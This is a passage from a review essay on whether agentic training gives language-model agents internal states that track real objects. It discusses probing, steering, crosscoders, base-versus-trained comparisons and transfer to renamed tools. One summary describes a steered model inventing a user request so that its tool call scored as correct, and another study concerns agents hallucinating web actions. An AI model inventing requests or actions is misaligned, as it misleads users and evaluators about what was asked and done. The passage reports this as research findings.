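The team then steered the model by pushing its layer 17 activations along a probe's direction, towards the "valid" side, just before the model wrote the selector. At the best strength, this turned 85.4% of invented actions into valid ones and 7.0% of valid actions into invented ones. At twice that strength, it fixed none of the invented actions and broke 96.9% of the valid ones.

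Aghzal and colleagues had much less success at finding which parts of the model were responsible. The best of the many combinations they tried, amplifying all the attention heads in layer 22 and weakening some other components, fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. They suggest that such tools may miss concepts that only arise when a model acts.

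Another test showed that the model could name a real element by using either the action list or the record of its own actions. When the team scrambled the activations for the action list, the model usually could no longer name elements that appeared only there. But in half of the valid steps, it had already used the same selector and could recover it from the record. An agent that relies on that record could keep naming a button after the site has removed it.

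### Does the direction track the page or the layout?

Next, Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions in the prompt from JSON, a standard data format with brackets and quotation marks, to a numbered list with the same selectors. The tasks stayed the same, but the probes became much less accurate, and steering with the original direction fixed fewer actions.

| Strength of the push | Fixed, original layout | Fixed, new layout | Broken, original layout | Broken, new layout |
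|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The samples seem to have been small, since the percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 invented actions being fixed in the original layout and 18 of 31 in the new one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could easily be anywhere from 10 to 45 percentage points.

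The simplest explanation for this intermediate result is that the direction tracks both the layout and whether an element is on the page. If it tracked only the layout, it should have had no effect once the layout changed, and if it tracked only the element's presence, it should have worked as well as before. A probe trained only on JSON prompts can't separate an element's being unavailable from whatever else distinguishes invented actions in those prompts, so its direction will include both.

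The model may also represent "this element isn't available" reliably, but in a somewhat different direction for each layout. The fault would then be in the probe. Aghzal and colleagues could check this by training a probe on both layouts and testing it on a third. The new layout also required the model to reply in the numbered format, so the drop in steering might have come from the change in the answer's format rather than the list's.

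Even a direction that worked in every layout might not represent anything on the page. An action counts as fixed if it appears in the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. The direction could therefore succeed by pushing the model to copy something from the list, without any state that represents a button or a search box. The early probe has a similar weakness, because invented elements are so often search boxes that it might detect only that the model plans to search. Testing the probe on pages that do have a search box would distinguish these possibilities. The model could search there without inventing an element, so a probe that still predicted an invented action would be detecting the plan to search.

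The list and the page also need to come apart. "Hallucinated" here means missing from the list, and the harness built the list from the page. If it overlooked a real search box, a model that named the box would count as inventing it. A test could therefore delete a real button from the list but leave it in the text version of the page:

| | In the list | Not in the list |
|---|---|---|
| On the page | Both kinds of state register it as present | Only a state that tracks the page does |
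| Not on the page | Only a state that tracks the list does | Neither does |

Aghzal and colleagues came close to this for another purpose. They took steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. The model produced an action outside the list 38% of the time. Some of these actions may have been the one they had removed, whose element was still on the page. In those cases, the model would have referred to the element correctly but been scored as hallucinating.

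For the same reason, the study doesn't give a clear example of a state that is wrong about its object. No state can refer to a search box that doesn't exist, so the state that could be wrong is one that represents the page as having a search box. But if the early probe detects that the search box is missing, the model has the right information and fails to use it. And if the probe detects only a plan to search, it hasn't found a state about the page.

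### Which of these models learned by acting?

Most of these models had no agentic training for the tasks that researchers studied. Othello-GPT and the models trained on children's speech learned to predict tokens, while IRIS and DIAMOND learned to predict what comes next on a screen. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to use tools, but Arghal and colleagues only prompted it to cross mazes. Aghzal and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training.

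Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) provide an exception in *From Actions to Understanding*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate expert attempts at simulated household chores and school science experiments. This training didn't reward success, so it resembles the first stage of NorthCUA's training more than the last. They estimated how promising each step was by letting the model continue from it many times, then trained probes to separate promising steps from failing ones. The probes were accurate at different layers and stages of a task, and early attempts to steer the model towards "success" improved its results.

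These probes measure how well the task is going, though, not anything about the objects in it. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, an agent had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It first searched the shelves, then acted as if the roll were in a drawer that didn't exist. A probe for failure might detect that something had gone wrong at that step, but it wouldn't show whether the model had any internal state about the roll.

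The table scores each result against the four criteria.

| Model | Can researchers read it out? | Does changing it change behaviour? | Does it follow the object across descriptions? | Can it be wrong about the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes, in the matching way | Not tested | Yes, when researchers edit it |
| IRIS and DIAMOND | Yes, for the ball | In IRIS, but perhaps not in the matching way | Not tested | Not tested |
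| Models of children's speech | Yes, as a link between note and word | Yes, for the link | Partly: it joins two forms of one word, or a picture and a word | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B in mazes | Yes, as a blurred map | Not for the map itself | Not tested | Perhaps: 57.9% of bad moves fit the map |
| Llama-2-7B on chores and science | Only how well the task is going | Early signs | Not tested | Not tested for objects |
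| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on websites | Only whether an action will be invented | Yes | Only in part | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for Othello-GPT, which has never acted. For models that act, the evidence is weakest in the third column, which matters most to the claim that acting adds only more text. Researchers could fill in that column with existing tools. They could show an agent the same mailbox as a table, a numbered list and a screenshot, and check whether the same internal state picks out Okafor's row in all three. If it did, they would still need to compare the model before and after agentic training to find out where that state came from.

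## Does agentic training create representations or put existing ones to use?

If researchers ran this comparison and found that the model formed the same state for Okafor's row before it had acted in software, then acting could not have created that state. Training *elicits* an ability or representation when it makes a model use one it already had. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning does beyond this.

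The answer matters most to people who think that rewarded action gives internal states their reference. In their view, agentic training keeps some states because they earn rewards. If pretraining built a state and agentic training left it unchanged, the state was selected during training on text. Externalists such as Koch can accept either result, because they trace reference to people's writing.

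Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that rewards for handling files may have given the old state a new function, as happened with the penguin's wing. Finding that training elicited an existing state therefore wouldn't rule out that it also gave the state a new function. The reply holds for a given model only if the rewards depended on the state because it carried information about the file.

### Can the untrained model already do it?

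The debate began over models' behaviour, mostly in mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to produce solutions that the base model (the version before this training) could already produce. Others, including Liu and colleagues, found that longer training let models solve problems that the base model could not.

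The usual test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Du and colleagues took 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and had the base model try each one 64 times. The base model succeeded in only 23.5% of attempts, but it solved all 29 problems at least once.

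With unlimited attempts, even a model with random weights would pass this test, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. The result is informative only because the test allowed just 64 attempts.

An equation in Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, shows why people expect elicitation. In their idealised account of reinforcement learning, the probability $p$ of a particular attempt changes at the rate

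$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (R - A)\,p$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward and $A$ is the current average reward. Attempts that do better than average become more common, but an attempt with probability zero stays at zero. This looks like a proof that rewards can only select from what is there. However, the equation treats every attempt separately, while in a real model they all depend on the same weights, so rewarding one can make a quite different one more likely. If training turns a one-in-a-billion attempt into a common one, calling that elicitation stretches the word.

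For tool use, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report that training does expand what a model can do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two linked searches. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who directed the film. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved.

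These counts are small. If the base model answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts on average, it would still fail all 64 attempts about half the time ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$). On 100 maths problems, which the training hadn't covered, the trained model also solved three that the base model didn't and failed three that the base model solved. Its first attempts at the linked questions were, if anything, slightly worse than the base model's (33.5% correct against 36.3%).

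The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third copy learned to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions, and it solved 73 of the linked questions. The copy trained on rewards solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Even so, Zhai and colleagues explain the effect of rewards as reweighting, in which the model shifts towards those of its existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. Their paper therefore supports the view that training creates the ability to solve new problems, but it suggests that this ability comes from strategies the model already had.

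### How to compare two versions of a model

To find out whether a representation is new, researchers have to compare the activations of both versions of the model. Raw activations are hard to compare because each number usually helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Du and colleagues trained one with 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

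Two autoencoders trained separately will number their features differently, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activations at the same layer and token.
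2. An encoder turns the two activation vectors into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. Two decoders, one for each model, try to rebuild that model's activations from the list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to make the rebuilt activations accurate while using few features.
5. The researchers compare how much each feature contributes to rebuilding each model.

For the last step, let $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{new}}$ be the vectors that feature $k$ adds to the two reconstructions when it is active. The score is

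$$r_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{new}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{new}} \rVert_1}$$

where the bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values. A score of 0.5 means that both models have the feature to the same degree, a score near 1 that only the trained model has it, and a score near 0 that only the base model does. If the two sums are 1 for the base model and 3 for the trained one, the score is 0.75. Such a score is ambiguous, because a feature that training merely made stronger could get it as well as one that training largely built.

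Du and colleagues use a simpler method. They train one ordinary autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and all the saved checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training), then freeze it. Each feature therefore stands for the same direction at every checkpoint, and they measure its change as its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start.

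### One feature for calling tools

The study closest to agentic training is *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. Each prompt listed some tools, and an answer counted as correct if it named one of them in a call. The researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. In 36 of these, they reserved some features for the base model and some for the trained one, so those features were exclusive to one model by design.

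Shportko and colleagues first replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them and let the model continue from there. On 100 new prompts, the trained model's score rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The base model's score rose from 0% to 6.8%, although nobody had changed its weights. They call this "capability spillover". The base model's gain ranged from 0 to 20 points depending on the crosscoder. It never produced the required format, but named a suitable tool in ordinary prose.

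The 6.8 points don't establish that the crosscoder brought out an ability the base model already had, because the crosscoder had learned from 40,000 examples of tool use and from the trained model's activations, and may have supplied the ability itself. The score also seems to depend on more than what training taught, since the trained model's result more than doubled when it was given an imperfect copy of its own activations. Shportko and colleagues did not search for the prompt that would elicit the most tool use from the base model, and they don't claim that it lacked the ability.

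The single feature comes from a separate experiment on the trained model. They looked for features that were active on tool-use prompts but not on general text, took the most distinctive one reserved for the trained model, and multiplied its contribution by 32. This raised correct calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With an ordinary crosscoder, which has no reserved features, steering one feature raised correct calls by 47.5 points, and the best result, 70 points, took 33 features. Because they steered the trained model, the result doesn't show that the same feature would let the base model call tools.

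The feature responds to formatting, such as the markers that open a tool call or a response. In one example, the prompt listed seven utilities for handling lists and text, and the model replied that the request was unclear and asked what the user wanted. After steering strengthened the feature, the model instead made up a request, to split the numbers 1 to 5 into chunks of two, and called the right utility for it. The scoring counted this as a correct call. The feature seems to govern whether the model makes a call, not what the call is about.

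### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

The other internal comparisons concern mathematics, where a model writes out a solution and is rewarded for the right answer but has no software to act on. Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of this training. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas grew stronger, while features that responded to things like the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

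They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, with these results:

| | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In these figures it recovers the whole gain, and the paper doesn't show where the 80% comes from. In either case, most of the gain is in how answers are presented. In one problem about DVDs, the base model worked out the correct answer, 7, but didn't put it between the required markers. The trained model did nearly the same arithmetic and added the markers. On one set of problems, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the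 base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On a harder set, the examples closed only about a third of the gap.

Du and colleagues found a small group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than a point. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain from training, so steering failed to reproduce the part that most resembles reasoning. As the models work through a solution, these features fade in the base model but stay active in the trained one. Training for another 2,000 steps also raised accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain.

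Shi and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B both ways on the same maths data. With either method, most features scored close to 0.5, so the trained models shared them with their base. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that scored above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. A three-way crosscoder, which covers the base model and both trained versions at once, showed the same pattern. If this held for agents, the imitation stages of training a system like NorthCUA would add more new features than the reinforcement learning stage.

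Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the reinforcement-trained models' better answers to general questions, using only questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. Strengthening 50 such features in the smaller base model corrected its answers to 36.3% of these questions on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. They conclude that the base model had the knowledge but didn't use it. However, OpenBookQA questions have four options, and the base model had chosen a wrong one each time, so switching to another option at random would correct a third of its answers. The larger model's results vary from 12.5% on OpenBookQA to 55.6% on SciQ, another test with four options, and only the SciQ result is clearly better than random switching. Strengthening randomly chosen features would show how many answers change to correct ones just because the model is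 disturbed.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions that OLMo-2-1B had got right, then trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints of the model's training. The probes did no better at later checkpoints, though they should have if reinforcement learning had given the model a clearer representation of mistakes. For one kind of mistake, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and scores for the other two kinds were just as flat. Meanwhile, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

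However, the first of these checkpoints comes from step 200, so the study doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning. In Du and colleagues' main run, about 86% of the strengthening had happened by step 50. If OLMo changed as early, most of the change happened before Bangera and Gupta's first measurement. A steady score also shows only that probes can find the information equally well at each checkpoint, since a new probe could score the same even if the representation had moved.

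### How different are two runs of the same training?

All these comparisons attribute any difference between a trained model and its base to training. But two runs of the same training also produce different models, because chance affects things like the order of the examples. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much such runs differ. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call functions, a form of tool use, and repeated each kind of training several times.

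They ran each model on 500 passages of general text and recorded which features in an earlier layer were active together with which features in a later one. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and measured the distance between two models as

$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

where $E$ and $E'$ are the models' sets of links. The table converts their distances into the approximate number of links, out of 10,000, that one model has and the other lacks.

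| Training | Base model against trained model | Two runs of the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| Preference-based (29 steps) | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| Reinforcement learning | 172–197 | 180–201 |

Supervised training clearly changes the model more than chance does. The effect of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, is borderline. The reinforcement-trained models differed no more from their base model than from each other, although they had become more accurate at calling functions. Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a change rather than the absence of one. Every run might have made the same small change, and general text is unlikely to reveal changes that appear only when a model calls functions.

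They also show that a large difference can't make up for too few runs. If training caused no more than the usual variation between runs, the base model would be like one more run, and each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. So even if all $k$ runs lie further from the base than from each other, the $p$-value can't be below $1/(k+1)$. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later did 20 supervised runs, and all of them passed.

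They didn't apply this test to crosscoder features, but it would be possible, and some of the other results need it more than others.

| Study | Task | What reruns would have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Shportko and colleagues | Tool use | That training concentrates tool calling in a few features, since they compare one trained model with one base |
| Zhai and colleagues | Tool use | That five questions gained and one lost is more than scatter between runs |
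| Du and colleagues | Maths | How much each feature changes; the main ones changed in the same direction in three runs that differed in data or algorithm |
| Shi and colleagues | Maths | That the few features specific to reinforcement learning exceed chance; the contrast with supervised training also appeared in a third model |
| Bangera and Gupta | Maths | That other runs are equally flat |

Repeating the training matters less for steering results, because they show what a feature does in the model being studied, however the model acquired it. But in a model from another training run, the same behaviour might depend on a different feature, or on many.

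### Features for particular files

None of these comparisons tests for a feature that represents a particular file, message or person. No published study seems to follow such a feature through agentic training, although work on emails or messages in particular may exist. The closest studies examine models that had already finished training.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a small file system. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked one. It occasionally received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the lock was now on or off, so it had to work this out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

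To measure what the model had registered about each file, Mouseli and Moayedi asked it whether the file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. These readings became less reliable after a file's lock status changed, and Qwen3-8B's leaned towards the old status. The readings also depended on different parts of the prompt than the agent's actions did. When the agent was given reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it acted on that reasoning instead of its own history. In this agent, the information about `beta.log` that guides the action seems to come mainly from what the model has just written. A comparison of features before and after training would miss that information unless it included those tokens.

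Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes on two models as they edited real software, to predict whether the current code would pass its tests. The probes scored up to 0.83 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. This is information about one changing object outside the model, but it could also be information about the task, since the code for an easy task is more likely to pass. Silva and colleagues think pretraining and later training both probably contribute, but they have no base model to compare with.

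### Has an old state acquired a new function?

The reply about new functions requires rewards to maintain something that was there before. Hu and colleagues show that they can do this with habits. In their idealised account, the share $I$ of attempts that use a tool changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where $C$ is the success rate of attempts with a tool and $D$ the success rate of those without. Tool use spreads only if it works better than doing without. Copies of one model first learned to use tools by imitation, some from examples with a single call and others from examples with four or more. After the same reinforcement learning, the first group's rate of tool use had risen from 68% to 75%, while the second group's had fallen from 51% to 5%. The second group had started out scoring 20 points worse with tools than without them.

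The best evidence about internal states comes from mathematics. The arithmetic features in Du and colleagues' study are present in the base model, training keeps them active for longer, and correct answers depend on them. This pattern supports the reply, but only for sums and not for anything the sums are about. The tool-calling feature supports the reply less. It contributes a format that the harness can read, so if rewards gave it a function, that function is presumably to open a tool call.

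Researchers could test the reply on the invoice task by training copies of one pretrained model, some with a checker that opens Okafor's mailbox and others with a checker that accepts any well-formed email. Before and after training, they would read out each copy's state for the chosen row and swap it for the state for Lindqvist's row. If every copy could tell the rows apart from the start, but the swap came to redirect the email much more reliably in the copies trained with the mailbox checker, training would have put an existing state to a new use. If researchers could read out the state only after training, and only in those copies, training would have created it.

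The swap might also work equally well in every copy, both before and after training. A defender could still say that rewards were maintaining the state, as natural selection keeps hearts working without changing them. To test that, researchers could damage the state, resume training with each checker, and see which checker leads to its repair.

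## Does what is learned by acting carry over to new environments and to language?

One test is to change the software after training and see whether the agent still succeeds. This is easier than damaging a state inside the model and then retraining it. If training taught the agent something about invoices and recipients, the agent should be able to use that knowledge in a redesigned mail program, and perhaps in answering questions.

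Someone who thinks that acting adds only more text would expect the agent to struggle when the text no longer resembles its training text. But an agent that was good enough with text could also cope with a new layout, so success wouldn't refute this view. Externalists such as Koch have no reason to predict either result, because they think "invoice" refers to invoices however badly the agent performs. Teleosemantics makes the most definite prediction. If rewards kept an internal state because it tracked the file, that state should still help when the file has a new name or appears in a different list. If it doesn't, the rewards probably selected for something about how the file was presented during training.

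Success in new software therefore supports reference without proving it. The amount of support depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{a state tracks the object})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{states track only the text})}$$

If the new program closely resembles the old one, both probabilities are high and we learn little from success. The table lists four ways to make the test harder and, for each, an explanation of success that would still need to be ruled out.

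| Test | In the invoice task | Another explanation of success |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed objects and tools | The client gets an invented name, or Send becomes Dispatch | The agent copies the new name from the prompt |
| New interface to the same objects | The address book appears as a numbered list instead of a table | Training included similar layouts |
| New application | The agent has to use a calendar | General habits, such as checking results, are enough |
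| Questions answered without acting | "What happens to a message if the address no longer exists?" | Pretraining already supplied the answer |

### Functional grounding

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "functional grounding" for a fit between how a system processes symbols internally and how an environment behaves. A functionally grounded system can use its symbols to model, predict and control what happens in that environment, whether physical or simulated. The term describes a competence, so it doesn't settle what the symbols refer to.

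Their method, GLAM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning in BabyAI-Text, a room on a grid that the model knows only from written descriptions. The model has six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". Its tasks include going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door, with eight irrelevant objects in the room. The model doesn't write freely. The harness works out how probable the model finds the words $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ of each command $a$ after the prompt $p$,

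$$P(a \mid p) \propto \prod_j P(w_j \mid p, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

and picks a command according to these probabilities. Reaching the goal earns a reward.

Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, succeeded in 80% of tasks after 250,000 training steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version that kept only its pretrained word embeddings was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. The training's success therefore depended mostly on what the model had already learned from text, which supports the view that such training elicits existing abilities.

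When Carta and colleagues then used object names that had never appeared in training, such as "tree", the trained model's success rate did not change. Invented names such as "faze dax" lowered it by 13%. Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%, to 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the untrained model. The trained model also scored 0.12 on a new combination of familiar tasks, picking up one object and then another, compared with 0.07 for the untrained model and 0.05 for random choices. When everything was translated into French, the trained model reached an object in 2% of attempts, compared with 30% for random choices.

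The model needs no knowledge of a "faze dax" to reach one, because the goal names it and the description says where it is. The model only has to match the two strings and work out the route. Its success is evidence that it learned how the descriptions relate to movement, as Carta and colleagues conclude. The failure with synonyms is more informative because the model could choose only among the new commands, so it can't have failed by producing an old one. The objects changed from one training episode to the next but the commands never did, so the rewards discouraged the model from relying on a particular object's name but not from relying on the words "go forward".

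Carta and colleagues also compared learning by acting with learning by imitation on the task of going to an object. The model trained on rewards scored 0.82, which fell to 0.74 with invented words. A copy that imitated a scripted expert fell by about as much, from 0.73 to 0.63. Another copy, which imitated the reward-trained model's moves, scored 0.69, and 0.70 with invented words. The model that learned by acting scored highest in both conditions, but these figures don't show that what it learned carried over better.

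Later researchers have used the word "grounding" more loosely. The survey *Grounding Open-Domain Knowledge from LLMs to Real-World Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2025) applies it to fitting a model's general knowledge to the states, actions and rewards of a task. It includes methods that change only the prompt, so a model can be "grounded" in this sense without learning anything from its actions.

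### The same situation in another format

Several of the same researchers returned to GLAM a year later to test the effect of changing only the format. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) wrote the same information in four ways. One format put each kind of information on its own line, another changed the order, a third used XML-like tags, and the last was ordinary prose. They trained models on BabyAI-Text and a set of household tasks.

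Two sizes of Flan-T5 trained on the first format succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks, up from at most 45% before training. Switching to prose lowered success by over 30%, and in BabyAI-Text the tags lowered it by a similar amount. The tasks and their objects were the same throughout.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the smallest model, different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in different formats had 0.38. Training on rewards barely changed either figure. Few studies of model internals have tested the criterion that a state should follow its object when the description changes. These models seem to do badly on it, but cosine similarity is a crude measure. A vector can be dominated by the format and still contain a small component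 that distinguishes situations. These models must have had such a component, because they succeeded in the format they trained on.

Training on all four formats made success more even across formats but hardly changed the similarities between activations. Aissi and colleagues then trained on one format and added a second objective that made activations more similar for the same situation in different formats and less similar for different situations. The similarity across formats rose to 0.81. In a fifth format that no model had trained on, the smallest model trained this way succeeded in 92% of household tasks, compared with 77% after ordinary training on the four formats. A model can therefore learn a useful internal state that tracks the situation across descriptions, but rewards alone didn't produce one.

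### Renamed tools

Renaming an agent's commands can badly hurt its performance even when it retains the skills the task requires. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested AgentLM-7B, which learned to use the simulated shop WebShop by imitating recorded attempts. Renaming the shop's two commands from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the model's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The model evidently retained the skills, because it scored 75.7 when an adapter gave the commands neutral names, such as "function_01", and translated its calls back for the shop. Perhaps "find" was close enough to "search" that the model kept writing "search", which the shop no longer accepted.

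*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) had reported this sensitivity earlier, in a more moderate form, across several environments. Training agents to imitate recorded attempts greatly improved their performance on the original interfaces, but only part of that improvement remained when researchers rewrote the interfaces. In some environments the agents handled the change well.

These agents learned by imitation. Tajdini and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct, well-formatted tool calls. Its accuracy on 2,501 test requests rose from 63.7% to 73.3%. On versions with typos, misleading extra tools, or a cheaper or faster tool under a new name, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 40.6%, so the gap between the two grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. In a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the gap narrowed from 10.2 to 8.4 points.

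Some of these tests don't measure knowledge of the tools. For example, an agent that keeps using a familiar weather tool when a cheaper one is available has ignored the price, but it still gets the forecast and hasn't confused the tools.

Tajdini and colleagues' remedy hides the tools' names and trains the model to choose equivalent tools under two versions of the same interface. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the altered one, the training penalises

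$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

which is zero when the model gives matching tools the same probabilities. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on the altered versions from 40.6% to 56.1%. Most of the gain came from simpler changes. Hiding the names from the reward-trained model added 8.9 points, training on varied interfaces another 4.7, and the new penalty only 1.9. Each figure comes from a single training run.

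Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared training by imitation with training by rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each way on questions about places and on calculations, then altered the tools. Some tools got random names like "Tool_2A3D". Others kept a familiar name but got a new description that forbade their use. The reward-trained model made fewer errors in both tests and relied more on the descriptions, although both models became less robust as training continued. The reward-trained model also did better when the task changed from looking up addresses to medical registration. But both models did much worse when a tool that used to come first now needed another tool's output. They often followed the old order even though the documentation stated the new one.

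An agent that reads a tool's description has learned something more useful than the tool's name. But this doesn't necessarily mean the agent has an internal state about that tool, because reading descriptions carefully is a skill that works for any tool.

### Teaching the agent what its actions do

Two recent methods teach the model to predict observations, which standard agentic training leaves out of the loss, before training it on task rewards.

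*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called SPA and tested it on Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. The model first plays the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one before each move. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model learns to imitate the corrected records before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. SPA also adds a clearer description to the raw grid, such as the coordinates of the player, box and target. The table shows the percentage of games that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct won in one attempt.

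| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Rewards only | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewards, with clearer descriptions | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

The program's clearer descriptions of the board account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA gains over rewards alone in Sokoban, but only about 6 of 49 in FrozenLake. The model made little progress when Chen and colleagues kept the same wording but filled in random coordinates, so the descriptions had to be true. Leaving the model's own mistaken states in the imitation data also lowered the final Sokoban score from 59.8% to 39.2%.

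All these tests use the game the model trained on. The model did poorly on different games. After training on Sokoban, it won 15.9% of FrozenLake games, slightly less than the 17.2% it won with no training. A model trained on small Sokoban boards with one box solved 0.9% of larger boards with two, compared with 0.1% for a model trained directly on the larger boards. Chen and colleagues count this as generalising to a harder version, but the model still failed more than 99% of the time. Transfer within a game worked better when the model could continue training. Learning to predict moves on a 4-by-4 FrozenLake board helped it learn faster from rewards on a 6-by-6 board.

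*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that rewards predictions directly. The model acts in the environment, and training then asks it to reason about what each action will do and write down the result. A separate model, $E$, turns the predicted reply $\hat{s}$ and the actual reply $s$ into vectors, and the prediction earns 1 if they are close enough:

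$$1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Using a threshold lets the model describe the same result in different words, but it could also allow a small mistake about which object is on the table to count as correct.

The researchers tested RWML on ALFWorld's household chores and on τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customers' problems with shops, airlines and phone service. The table gives success rates in percent. ALFWorld's second test set has familiar kinds of chores in rooms that weren't used in training.

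| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| RWML only | 34.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Task rewards only | 82.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then task rewards | 86.7 | 90.1 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict the consequences of actions clearly helped, even when the model received no reward for finishing a chore. The benefit carried over to new rooms, but the commands there were the same and the furniture was mostly of the same kinds. The τ²-Bench test used new cases from the same three businesses. Neither result shows that what the model learned in one kind of environment, such as a kitchen, would help it in a very different one, such as an airline.

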